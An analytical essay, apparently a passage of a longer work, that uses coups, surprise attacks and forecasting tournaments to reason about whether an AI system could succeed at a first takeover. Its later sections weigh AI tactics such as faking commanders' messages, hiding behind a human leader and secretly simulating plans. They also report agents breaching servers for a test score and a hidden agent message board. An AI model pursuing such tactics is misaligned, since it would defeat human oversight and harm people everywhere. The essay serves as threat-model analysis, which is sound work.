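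## Whether coup plotters learn from other countries' coups

Most people who try to overthrow their government try only once. They can't rehearse against the real government, and those who fail often go to prison or die. But they can easily find accounts of many of the hundreds of coups attempted since 1950. If plotters do better by learning from coups in other countries, AI systems might similarly get better at takeover by learning from attempts in which they played no part.

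### How often coups succeed

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne published a list of the world's coup attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have kept updating it. The list includes any illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. In October 2024 the list contained 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so these totals may change.

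A success rate of 50% is high for people who have mostly never attempted a coup before, and it is about the same as the 49% for the years up to 2010. Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* reported in 2016 that attempts had become rarer since the Cold War and that Powell and Thyne had found the success rate rising. But such trends are unreliable because there are so few attempts. In a decade with 35 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

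Even a flat success rate doesn't show that plotters have failed to improve, because they choose when to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters launch a coup as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. Suppose success is worth $B$ to them and failure costs them $C$. They should then act once their chance of success is above

$$\frac{C}{B+C}$$

This minimum is 50% if plotters would lose as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding, and 67% if they would lose twice as much. More skilled plotters would reach the minimum sooner, or against stronger governments, but they would still launch at about the same odds, so their skill would lead to more attempts. The number of attempts has fallen since the Cold War, but that may be because governments have become harder to overthrow or because fewer officers want to overthrow them.

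Experience at home doesn't seem to raise the success rate either. In eleven of the countries with the most attempts, including Bolivia, Argentina and Sudan, 68 of 154 attempts succeeded (44%), compared with 177 of 337 (53%) in the rest of the world. Rulers in coup-prone countries have also had more practice at stopping coups, which may have offset whatever the plotters learned.

### Why officers join

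In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh considers three theories of what decides a coup once it has begun. Lawfare lists them as battles, elections and coordination games. The stronger side wins a battle, while officers in an election back the side they prefer. Singh argues that coups are coordination games, in which each officer mainly wants to be on the same side as the others. Officers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will work, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous it is for them to choose the wrong side.

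Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 10 by joining one that fails. If he stays loyal, he loses 5 if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. When he thinks the coup has a chance $p$ of success, he does better by joining if

$$p - 10(1-p) > -5p$$

which means that $p$ has to be above 62.5%. If he liked the plotters more, he might gain 3 from their success instead of 1, but that would lower the threshold only to 56%. A convincing report that most of the army had already joined could raise his estimate of $p$ from 20% to 90%, so it would affect his choice far more than his politics would.

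Plotters persuade senior officers that most of the army has defected. Even if this is false at first, most of the army does defect if enough of the officers believe it. Singh calls this bluff "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and it is why plotters hurry to radio and television stations. Singh's advice, as summarised in War on the Rocks, is to leave justifications out of the broadcast and insist that the coup has already won.

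Singh also finds that plotters' chance of success rises with their rank. Generals have the connections and influence to control what other officers hear. If force or tactical skill decided the outcome, middle-ranking officers should do at least as well as generals, because they usually have combat experience and direct command of troops. Capozza similarly observes that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower.

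This suggests that position matters more than military skill, but rank is an imperfect measure of position. Generals have also had longer to learn politics, and may be better at judging when a government is weak. High rank doesn't guarantee success either. The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, and their coup collapsed within three days.

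In July 2023 Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, detained the president. The army's leaders backed him the next day, saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed. In August 2026 soldiers rose against Tchiani's government. According to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026), they attacked the presidential palace, the airport and the state television station, which went off the air for a little over an hour. By the evening, the presidential guard had retaken the air base at the airport with help from Russian forces.

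The soldiers of 2026 had a recent example of a successful coup in their own capital, and they chose sensible targets. They also had numbers, since state media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", as The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reports. But they seem to have been mostly junior officers and frontline troops, and this time the guard was on the other side. Silencing a television station also doesn't tell the rest of the army that the coup has won. (The soldiers' demands were unclear, so some of them may have intended a mutiny and not a coup.)

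### What crosses borders

Plotters can learn from earlier coups through published advice. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, from the late 1960s, uses earlier coups to give general advice, such as which forces to neutralise and which buildings to seize. Nobody has shown that plotters who read it do better than those who don't. Governments can read it too, and scholars who study how rulers protect themselves still cite it.

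Some of the advice is also out of date. Capturing the main television station is less useful now that a president can broadcast from a phone. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, soldiers made a presenter on state television read out their statement, but President Erdoğan then appeared on another channel by video call and asked people to resist.

Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether a coup in one country makes an attempt in another more likely. Richard Li and William Thompson tested this in 1975 with data for 1946 to 1970. They found that the number of coups in a region in one year was related to the number the year before, and took this as evidence of contagion.

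*Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) points out that coups can cluster without causing each other. Suppose every country in one region has a 10% chance of a coup each year because its institutions are weak, and every country in another region has a 1% chance. Coups will then often follow each other in the first region and rarely in the second, even if no plotter hears about a coup abroad. A recession or a change in superpower policy can produce the same pattern by raising the risk in many countries at once. Li and Thompson did not account for either possibility.

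Miller and colleagues tested whether coups spread between countries, using data from 1950 to 2010. They ran nearly 1.2 million versions of their analysis, with different control variables, time windows of one to ten years, and seven definitions of which countries might influence each other, such as neighbours, allies and trading partners. Successful coups abroad significantly raised the risk of an attempt at home in only 2.1% of the versions, and chance alone would produce about 2.5%. Using the same method, they found that protests do spread between countries.

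Miller and colleagues explain the difference between protests and coups by who needs to learn. Protesters are mostly amateurs, and a successful movement abroad can show them what to do and when to protest. Army officers already know how to use force and can usually talk to each other directly. They most need to know which of their colleagues would join them, and they can't learn that from a coup in another country. In their case research, Miller and colleagues found little evidence that coup leaders share information with plotters elsewhere.

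This is strong evidence against a large average effect of foreign coups on the number of attempts. It is weaker evidence about technique, because the tests don't measure whether a coup abroad makes an attempt that has already begun more likely to succeed. Plotters and rulers might also learn equally fast from the same event, which would leave the risk unchanged, as in the two-sided learning model described earlier.

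### What rulers copy

Rulers have good reason to learn from others, because they may not survive their first mistake. Of 73 West African leaders between 1960 and 2004, 14 died violently, 17 went into exile and 21 were arrested, when they lost power or later.

A common precaution is counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides the armed forces into rival organisations so that no single one can easily take over. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, tested whether rulers copy it, using data on 145 countries from 1976 to 2005. If $s_j$ is the share of a country's troops in organisation $j$, the effective number of organisations is

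$$\frac{1}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

A single army counts as 1, and two equal forces count as 2. An army with 80% of the troops and a presidential guard with 20% together count as about 1.5.

Rulers followed countries with a similar history of coups, but the effect was small. If the average number of organisations among a country's peers rose by one, the country's own number rose by 0.01 to 0.03 in the short run and by roughly 0.04 to 0.1 in the long run, depending on the model. Having a similar type of government made no reliable difference.

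Miller and colleagues also found that rulers divided their forces slightly more after coups in their region. So there is better evidence that governments learn from coups abroad than that plotters do. But governments may not be learning the right lesson, since countries with more military organisations in the same study had neither fewer coup attempts nor fewer successful coups. Böhmelt and colleagues leave open whether a policy that works in one country also works in the countries that copy it.

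### Africa since 2020

The data behind these studies end in 2010 or earlier, before the recent series of coups in Africa. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful military takeovers and five failures between 2020 and December 2025, and its headline suggests that copycats are taking note of others' success. Mali and Burkina Faso had two takeovers each, and Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Niger, Sudan, Chad, Madagascar and Gabon had one each. Adding the failure in Niger in 2026 gives 11 successes in 17 attempts, or 65%. This is above the historical average, but 17 tosses of a fair coin produce 11 or more heads about one time in six.

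If these plotters did learn from each other, they may have learned that a coup can be worth the risk, or they may have learned how to carry one out. Plotters who see foreign juntas stay in power for years may expect more from success. If $B$ doubles in the formula above and $C$ stays the same, the lowest chance of success worth accepting falls from 50% to 33%, so there should be more attempts and a larger share of them should fail. Better technique should also lead to more attempts, but without lowering the success rate.

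In Africa, attempts became more frequent and the success rate did not fall. This could reflect better technique, but it could also reflect political crises, which improve every plotter's chances, skilled or not. The United Nations' development agency, UNDP (2026), analyses the events of 2025 in terms of long-standing weaknesses, political developments and immediate triggers. In Madagascar, an elite army unit removed the president during a mass uprising by young people. In Guinea-Bissau, senior officers seized power days after an election that both main candidates claimed to have won. In Niger in 2026, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), lower-ranking soldiers were angry about a war that the junta had promised to win and was losing. These opportunities came from domestic events, and 17 cases are too few to show whether foreign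 examples helped anyone to use them.

Defenders may also have learned from earlier coups. After the 2023 coup in Niger, West African governments threatened to use force but never did. When soldiers attempted a coup in Benin in December 2025, regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened and the attempt failed, according to ADF Magazine. On Singh's account, even a little outside help could be decisive, because a foreign pilot doesn't have to guess which side the local officers will choose. But two failed coups that involved foreign forces, in Benin and in Niger, are not enough to establish a pattern.

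### The plots that never became coups

Powell and Thyne's list includes only plots whose members acted openly, so it leaves out those that were betrayed, abandoned or never discovered. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, separately records conspiracies that governments thwarted. Its record must still miss plots that stayed secret, and it may include some that rulers invented to justify arresting their rivals.

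The list leaves out plots that collapsed before launch, which makes plotters look more competent than they are. If there were one such plot for every attempt on the list, only 25% of all plots would have succeeded, and if there were three, only 12% would have.

Many plots probably collapse early because every new member is a risk. If each recruit has a 2% chance of betraying the plan, a group of 20 has a 67% chance of keeping it secret, and a group of 50 has a 36% chance. A plotter can read much more about how others captured a palace than about how they decided whom to trust in the months before.

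### From colonels to AI systems

Coups are good evidence that a first attempt can succeed without personal practice. Some of the plotters' competence comes from ordinary military work, which trains officers to plan operations and move troops. This fits the argument that skill carries over from other tasks. But the advantage of rank suggests that much of their success comes from the posts they already hold. The equivalent for an AI system would be the access that people give it, for example to military communications or its developer's computers, and a system with that access could be more dangerous than a much more capable one without it.

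There is less support for the idea that failed attempts supply the missing trials. The success rate of coups has not clearly risen over hundreds of attempts, and foreign examples seem to have little effect. AI systems might learn more from each other than officers do, because they often face the same software. A way into one server may work on thousands of others, as the agents at OpenAI found in July 2026, whereas knowing which colonel will defect in Mali does not help plotters in Gabon. We should therefore expect technical lessons about a takeover to spread more easily than political ones.

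A coup also needs other people to join, or at least to stand aside. Soldiers, police officers and tax collectors mostly keep working under the new ruler, so the plotters take over a state that already functions. Copies of one AI model with a shared goal might not need to persuade each other, but they would still need people to obey them or machines to replace those people. Singh's account suggests that a system that could imitate commanders or control their messages might get people to obey with hardly any force, by convincing each officer that the others had already changed sides.

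That would work only if officers expected joining to make them safer. In the example above, the officer joins a likely winner because he loses 5 by opposing it. Suppose he instead expects to lose 10 if an AI system wins, whatever he does, and 10 if he joins it and it fails. He is then certain to lose 10 if he joins, but loses 10 by staying loyal only if the AI wins, so he should stay loyal unless he is certain it will win. An AI system would have to make a believable promise to protect its supporters, or hide its role behind a human leader.

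A takeover would also have to achieve more than a coup, which counts as a success if the plotters control one country for a week. A takeover would have to last and include every country that could reverse it. If a system had to overthrow ten governments at once and had an independent 50% chance against each, it would succeed about one time in a thousand. Its chances would be better if the governments depended on the same software or AI model, since a single failure could then disable several of them.

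## Whether surprise attacks succeed without rehearsal

Coup plotters can hardly practise, because most of the soldiers they need don't yet know about the plot. An army planning to attack another country can drill its troops for months or years, but the attack may happen only once, and the enemy takes no part in the drills. Surprise attacks therefore show how much of a one-time operation people can prepare for, and how the parts they can't prepare for turn out.

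### What six attackers practised

Japan had a recent precedent when it planned its attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii. In November 1940, 21 British biplanes flew from an aircraft carrier and disabled three battleships in the Italian port of Taranto. A Japanese naval officer visited Taranto to study the results, although historians disagree about how much the raid influenced Japan's plan. Pearl Harbor is only about 12 metres deep, so torpedoes dropped from aircraft would usually have hit the bottom. Japanese pilots spent months practising low drops in a bay at home, and engineers added wooden fins that kept the torpedoes from diving too deep. The fleet also rehearsed the whole air attack, but no navy had ever secretly sent six carriers across an ocean for a single raid.

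Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967 also followed years of practice. Pilots bombed mock airfields in the desert, and ground crews learned to refuel and rearm a jet in under ten minutes. Britain and France had used the same idea in 1956, when they destroyed much of the Egyptian air force on the ground. The new part was sending nearly every Israeli combat aircraft at once, with about a dozen left to defend the country.

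In October 1973 Egypt sent five divisions across the Suez Canal to attack the eastern bank, which Israel had held since 1967. Its engineers had to open gaps in a high sand wall on the far bank. They did this with powerful water pumps, an idea from the building of the Aswan Dam, after practising on copies of the wall. Egypt lost a few hundred men in the crossing, though its planners had feared losing thousands.

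The American attempt in April 1980 to rescue more than fifty hostages held in Iran failed before the rescuers got near them. Eight helicopters were to meet transport planes at a desert landing site at night, and the mission needed at least six of them to continue. Only five were fit to go on, so the commanders called off the mission. A helicopter then hit a transport plane, and eight men died.

Hamas trained openly for its attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, storming mock Israeli positions and releasing videos of the exercises. In the attack, its fighters and their allies killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones hidden in lorries to attack Russian bombers at four air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Its pilots had flown similar drones in combat for years, and its security service said it had used old bombers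 in a museum to train software to recognise the planes' weak points.

| Attack | Rehearsed | Borrowed | Tried for the first time | Result on the day | Result for the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Shallow torpedo drops, then the whole air attack | The raid on Taranto | Six carriers on one secret voyage | Success | Failure |
| Israel's air strike, 1967 | Bombing mock airfields, fast refuelling | The air strikes of 1956 | Using almost the entire air force at once | Success | Success, though war returned in 1973 |
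| Egypt's canal crossing, 1973 | Crossing water, cutting through sand walls | Soviet methods, pumps from dam-building | Crossing the real canal under fire | Success | Mostly success, through diplomacy |
| US rescue in Iran, 1980 | Separate parts only | Israel's hostage rescue at Entebbe, 1976 | The whole mission together | Failure | Failure |
| Hamas's attack, 2023 | Breaching defences, taking captives | Drone tactics, earlier kidnappings | Breaching the border in dozens of places at once | Success | Mostly failure |
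| Ukraine's drone strike, 2025 | Flying drones, recognising aircraft | Three years of drone warfare | Launching from lorries deep inside Russia | Success | Partial success |

In each of the five attacks that succeeded on the day, the attackers had practised the opening moves closely. There had also been at least one earlier example of each kind of attack as a whole, which would not be true of a first takeover.

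The failure in Iran is the best evidence that practising the parts is not enough. An official review, summarised in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, found the preparation adequate except for weak command and the lack of a full dress rehearsal. According to the State Department's *After Action Report*, four helicopters and a transport plane practised refuelling in the desert during the last two weeks of preparation. But the different services never rehearsed the whole operation together. The review judged that a full-scale exercise would probably have "ironed out" the weaknesses in command, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

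A rehearsal would not have fixed everything. The review also called for more helicopters. If each helicopter had an 80% chance of arriving fit to continue, the chance of at least six doing so would be about 80% with eight helicopters and about 97% with ten. These figures assume independent failures, but the real helicopters flew into the same dust. The War Zone's *How The Iran Hostage Rescue Was Supposed To Go Down* quotes the review's conclusion that there was little margin for mistakes or "plain bad luck".

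The planners skipped the full rehearsal largely to keep the plan secret. This can be sensible. If a plan has a 50% chance of working without a rehearsal and 70% with one, the rehearsal is worth holding only if its chance of giving the plan away is below 29%. If a second rehearsal would raise 70% to 75%, the acceptable risk falls to about 7%. Hamas avoided this problem by training so often and so publicly that observers stopped treating its exercises as a warning.

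### McRaven's theory of small forces

William McRaven, the American admiral who later commanded the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, studied how small forces defeat much larger ones. His book *Spec Ops* examines eight operations, from the Second World War to the 1970s. His central idea is relative superiority, which an attacking force, usually the smaller one, has when it gains a decisive advantage over a larger or well-defended enemy. This resembles the decisive strategic advantage discussed in debates about AI, but it is local and temporary. The attacker has to reach it, usually at the moment of greatest risk, and then keep it until the mission is over.

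In May 1940, 69 German soldiers landed by glider on top of the Belgian fort of Eben Emael, which had a garrison of 650. The Germans had the advantage within five minutes, although the Belgians fought on for another day. Nobody had used gliders this way in battle before. But according to The Objective Standard (2011), the men had practised until each pilot could land at night within 15 to 30 yards of his target, and had trained on harder forts in Czechoslovakia.

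McRaven derives six principles from such cases: simplicity, security, repetition, surprise, speed and purpose. All six are meant to reduce friction, the military term for the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. Repetition makes routine actions automatic and exposes flaws in the plan, and The Objective Standard quotes him as calling it "indispensable". The Iranian rescue fits the theory well, since the plan was complicated and the rescuers never rehearsed it in full. The attacks of 1941 and 1967 also fit it well, although they were much larger than the raids he had in mind.

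These matches don't remove a weakness in the theory, which is that McRaven set out to study a selected group of successful missions, as Sandboxx's *Spec Ops* explains. If 90% of successful raids were thoroughly rehearsed, we would learn little about the value of rehearsal without knowing the figure for failed raids, which could be 85%. In 1942 the Allies twice rehearsed a raid on the French port of Dieppe, but more than half of the Canadians who took part were killed, wounded or captured. Conversely, German paratroopers freed Mussolini from a mountain hotel in 1943 after only a few days of planning. Johnson (1995), in *Beyond Surprise*, argues that many special operations succeeded without surprise, another of the six principles.

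Some of McRaven's own cases also depended on things nobody had rehearsed. In 1941 the Italian diver Luigi Durand de la Penne rode a slow underwater craft into Alexandria harbour to attack a British battleship. The craft sank into the mud, his partner lost consciousness and floated to the surface, and he spent forty minutes moving the explosives into place alone. This success also came after Italian crews had failed on several missions with the same kind of craft.

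Rehearsal seems to help, but these cases can't show how much. They do show that it works best where the practice site closely resembles the target. *The Abbottabad raid and the theory of special operations* (Wirtz, 2021) traces the influence of McRaven's theory on the 2011 bin Laden raid. The team trained on a full-size model of the compound, but the model had wire fences where the real compound had solid walls. The walls disturbed the air under one helicopter, which crashed in the yard. The mission succeeded anyway because the team had planned for the loss of a helicopter.

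### Why defenders ignore warnings

An attacker's success also depends on whether the defenders act on what they know. In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders don't believe the warnings they receive, not because intelligence services fail to warn them. Ten days before Pearl Harbor, the American commanders in Hawaii received a "war warning", though it didn't mention Hawaii as a target. On the morning of the attack, a radar station detected the approaching aircraft, but an officer assumed they were American. Israel obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack more than a year before October 2023, but judged it beyond Hamas's abilities.

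Segal, Ahn and Jalota (2012) argue in *The Yom Kippur War* that American and Israeli leaders had ruled out total war in 1973 and so failed to expect a limited one. The leaders were looking only for signs of total war, and Egypt's preparations didn't match them.

Attackers achieve surprise too often for foolish defenders to be the explanation. *Strategic Surprise*, Azar Gat's essay for the Israeli research institute INSS, lists 13 wars of the 20th century that opened with an attempt at surprise. The attacker achieved it in all 13. Gat concludes that closed minds and groupthink are weak explanations, because defenders who differed in these respects were all surprised.

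He gives better explanations. Massed troops are usually visible, but they may be there for an exercise, because the other side fears an attack, or as a bluff to win concessions, as American officials thought when Iraq gathered its army near Kuwait in 1990. If a country sees two threatening build-ups a year and is attacked once in twenty years, an officer who dismisses every build-up will be right 39 times out of 40. Full mobilisation each time makes sense only if being caught unprepared does more than forty times as much harm as mobilising. Israel did raise its readiness in the spring of 1973, when no attack came, and this made the next warning harder to believe.

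The same thing happened with AI in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff discovered the agents' message board and saw no need to stop the run. An attacker can also make innocent explanations more plausible, as Egypt did with its regular exercises, so the defenders' error is partly due to the attacker's skill.

Gat's record of 13 successes in 13 attempts may overstate how easy surprise is. Even if the true success rate were 80%, a perfect record would occur about 5% of the time. The list also includes only attacks that went ahead. Gat answers that historians know these wars too well to have missed failed attempts, and that even if attackers could wait for a good moment, it is remarkable that every decision to attack was right. But waiting could explain much of the record, because an attacker who sees that the enemy is ready can call off the attack and never appear on the list. War Room, an American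 army journal, points out that intelligence services thwart far more attacks than succeed, and that the thwarted ones attract less attention. That remark covers attacks on American targets in general and doesn't contradict Gat's count of wars, but it shows that a list of famous surprises can leave out many thwarted attacks.

The Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* observes that collecting better intelligence often fails to improve the analysis, and gives Iran's misreading of Israel in June 2025 as a recent case. The clearest exception is the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when American intelligence announced the approximate date in advance. Gat suspects that the information came from a source inside the Russian leadership, which a defender can't count on having.

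Defenders can limit the damage from a surprise attack even if they fail to predict it. In early October 1973 Israeli intelligence still thought war unlikely, but because of what Syria was capable of, the army raised the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177. Gat says this precaution and an earlier decision to keep a reserve brigade's equipment nearby saved the area. On 7 October 2023 the troops near Gaza were not even on the standard dawn alert. The defenders' preparations, rather than the attackers' skill, seem to explain much of the difference between these outcomes.

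### When to use up a surprise

A resource for surprise, such as a broken code, a double agent or an unknown software flaw, often works only once because using it reveals it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asks when to risk such a resource and when to save it for something more important. During the Second World War, Britain controlled a network of German spies and had them send mostly harmless information for years, saving the largest deception for the Normandy landings of 1944.

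Axelrod illustrates the problem with a dice game, and his results fit the following rules. Each roll of a die sets the stakes, from 1 to 6. If you use the surprise, you win twice the roll in dollars and the game ends. If you hold it back, you lose the roll in dollars and roll again. You choose the lowest roll at which you will use the surprise.

If that threshold is 3, you act on a 3, 4, 5 or 6. These average 4.5, so acting wins $9 on average. Each roll has a one in three chance of being too low, so there is an average of half a low roll before you act. Each low roll costs $1.50 on average, so the game is worth $9 − $0.75 = $8.25, which is more than with any other threshold.

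| Lowest roll at which you act | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 |
| 2 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $8.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 |
| 6 | −$3.00 |

To see why 3 is best, compare acting with waiting. On a roll of 2, acting wins $4, while waiting costs $2 but leaves you with a game worth $8.25, a total of $6.25. On a roll of 3, acting wins $6 and waiting is worth only $5.25. In general, if $V$ is the value of the game, you should act on a roll $s$ when

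$$2s > V - s$$

which here means any roll above 2.75.

A surprise can also be lost while its owner waits. Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call the chance that an unused resource still works a year later its persistence, $P$, and the chance that it survives being used its stealth. For a surprise that never works twice, stealth is zero. If $w$ is the value today of a dollar next year, the owner should act when the stakes exceed $wPV$. With $w = 0.9$, stakes equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and no cost of waiting apart from delay and the risk of loss, their formula gives these thresholds:

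| Chance that the unused surprise lasts another year | Lowest stakes at which to act |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 4 |
| 100% | 5 |

So an attacker should quickly use a software flaw that someone is about to fix, but save one that nobody is likely to find. Axelrod and Iliev apply this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The worm relied on four unknown flaws, and someone might have found any of them. The stakes were also high, so the attackers had good reason to use it quickly.

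They also criticise China for cutting off exports of rare earths, metals needed in electronics, during a minor dispute with Japan in 2010. They think this wasted a powerful weapon, because importers responded by investing in other suppliers. The example is less convincing now, because China restricted rare earths again in 2025 and still hurt American and European manufacturers. Some defenders learn of a weakness and don't repair it, so even an obvious attack may work twice.

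When a surprise does work only once, defenders can learn little from good behaviour when the stakes are low. Axelrod warns that leaders may become overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes are large, and Axelrod and Iliev add that it is a mistake to judge vulnerability from low-stakes events. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his example of a thief who doesn't bother to steal ten dollars. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed valuable security flaws for the sake of a test score. This is some evidence that current systems don't hold back surprise attacks for when the stakes are higher, though a system that was doing so would not reveal itself in incidents like this one.

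The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how quickly a surprise can lose its value. The crews of the first three aircraft had no reason to expect a suicide attack. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) points out that the people on the fourth had learned from the fate of the others. They fought back, and the aircraft never reached its target. Anyone who plans several surprises at once has to expect that defenders will know about the earlier ones by the time the later ones happen.

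### Success on the day and success in the aim

The attack on Pearl Harbor was a great operational success. Japan lost 29 aircraft, killed about 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. It wanted to keep the American fleet away while it conquered South-East Asia, and then to negotiate from strength. Instead, the United States declared war the next day, repaired six of the eight battleships, and fought until Japan surrendered. Japan had also opened its war with Russia in 1904 with a surprise attack on a fleet. That was a useful precedent for planning Pearl Harbor but a misleading guide to the American response, because the war with Russia had ended in a negotiated peace.

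Even a well-executed raid can fail to achieve its aim. In November 1970, after many rehearsals, American troops landed by helicopter at Son Tay, a prison camp in North Vietnam, to free prisoners. McRaven considers the raid the best modern example of a successful special operation. But the troops found no prisoners because, as Small Wars Journal notes, North Vietnam had already moved them. The move took place in July.

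Surprise worked in all 13 wars on Gat's list, but by a rough count the attackers clearly achieved their main aim in only four: Japan in 1904, China against India in 1962, Israel in 1967 and the Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia in 1968. They clearly failed in six, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The other three had mixed results. A lecture from the Center for Homeland Defense and Security likewise warns that the side that achieves surprise can then suffer a devastating setback.

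Attackers can't easily rehearse the enemy's response, because it depends on choices that the attack provokes. Hamas wanted captives to exchange for prisoners, and Israel had released more than a thousand for a single soldier in 2011. Hamas eventually exchanged its hostages for many prisoners, but Israel devastated Gaza and killed most of the leaders who had planned the attack. Hamas's allies never joined the war with the force it had hoped for. Ukraine destroyed bombers that Russia can't easily replace, but Russia continued its missile attacks.

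Egypt in 1973 is the opposite case. Its army crossed the Suez Canal as planned, but when it advanced further a week later, it lost about 250 tanks in a day, and Israeli troops then crossed the canal in the other direction. Egypt still got most of what it wanted because the war led to negotiations that returned the Sinai peninsula. Its president had planned a limited war to restart diplomacy, so he didn't need to win every later battle.

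A failed attempt also provokes a response. After the US tried to rescue its hostages in 1980, Iran dispersed them, which made a second attempt much harder. The Department of Defense's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* (2025) credits the failure with the creation of a special operations command and better joint training. Those lessons didn't help free the hostages, who came home through negotiations in January 1981.

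### What a simulation would leave out

An AI system might avoid the usual conflict between rehearsal and secrecy. It could simulate a plan thousands of times without moving any soldiers, if it had enough computing power and nobody noticed how it was using it. Simulating an attack on software could be close to a full rehearsal, since a copy of a program behaves like the original. A simulation of buildings and machines would be more like the model of bin Laden's compound, which was accurate except for the detail that brought down a helicopter. The system could not check a simulation of the world's reaction to a takeover against a real case.

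Planners who can't check a simulation may also adjust it to suit the plan. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played out the operation as a war game. According to one of them, the umpire overruled a result in which American bombers sank two of their carriers. Japan lost four carriers in the battle. An AI system that didn't adjust its simulation might still have a similar problem. If it simulates a million plans and picks the one with the best result, it will tend to pick a plan that exploits the simulation's errors. The more plans it compares, the more of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is likely to come from those errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models that similarly learned to exploit the mistakes of an imitation rater.

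An AI system might avoid this problem with a plan that leaves nobody able to respond. Japan lost because American shipyards and factories were far beyond its reach. If, on the first day, an AI system took control of everything its opponents could use against it, succeeding that day would almost amount to achieving its aim. But such an attack would be far harder than any in the table, and the system would have to know in advance which of its opponents' resources matter.

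The system could instead proceed as Egypt did, with limited moves that leave people a reason to negotiate. Each move would give it information about how people really react, which no simulation can supply. Leaders who expect only an all-out takeover might overlook such moves, as Israel's leaders overlooked the possibility of a limited war. But the system would use up some of its surprises, and people would have more chances to respond while they still could.

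## Whether good judgement on many questions carries over to a unique one

An AI system planning a takeover couldn't test beforehand how governments and other AI systems would react, so it would have to rely on its judgement. Forecasting tournaments test people's judgement about events that happen only once. Participants estimate the probability that, for example, Greece will leave the eurozone by a certain date, and are scored on their estimates. Nobody can practise on the event itself, but a tournament can include hundreds of such events, enough to show whether some people are reliably better forecasters than others.

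### How to score a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the score is

$$(p-o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles the figures.)

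Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 90% to two events that don't. Her scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, an average of 0.31. Her one confident mistake makes her average worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% every time.

If the true chance of an event is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

This is lowest when $p=q$, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate. The part $q(1-q)$ is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

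Nobody knows $q$ for a unique event, so we can't tell from a single forecast whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Researchers group many forecasts and check, for example, whether about 70% of the events forecast at 70% happened. The table compares three forecasters on 100 questions. Two of them can separate 50 events of which 70% happen from 50 of which 30% happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
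|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| Informed | 70% for the likelier events, 30% for the others | 0.21 |
| Informed but overconfident | 90% for the likelier events, 10% for the others | 0.25 |

The uninformed forecaster is perfectly calibrated because half of the events happen, but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. The overconfident forecaster can tell them apart, but loses the whole benefit by giving probabilities that are too extreme.

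### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran the best-known forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed, and more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, as Schoemaker and Tetlock report in *Superforecasting* (2016). The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year by a wide margin.

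*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and with or without training in probability. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. It improved Brier scores by roughly 6 to 11% in each year. Tetlock later put teams' advantage over individuals at 23%.

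*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. People did better if they scored well on reasoning tests, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They were also well calibrated. Moore, Swift and colleagues found in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2016) that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and by about 1 point among those who had both training and a team.

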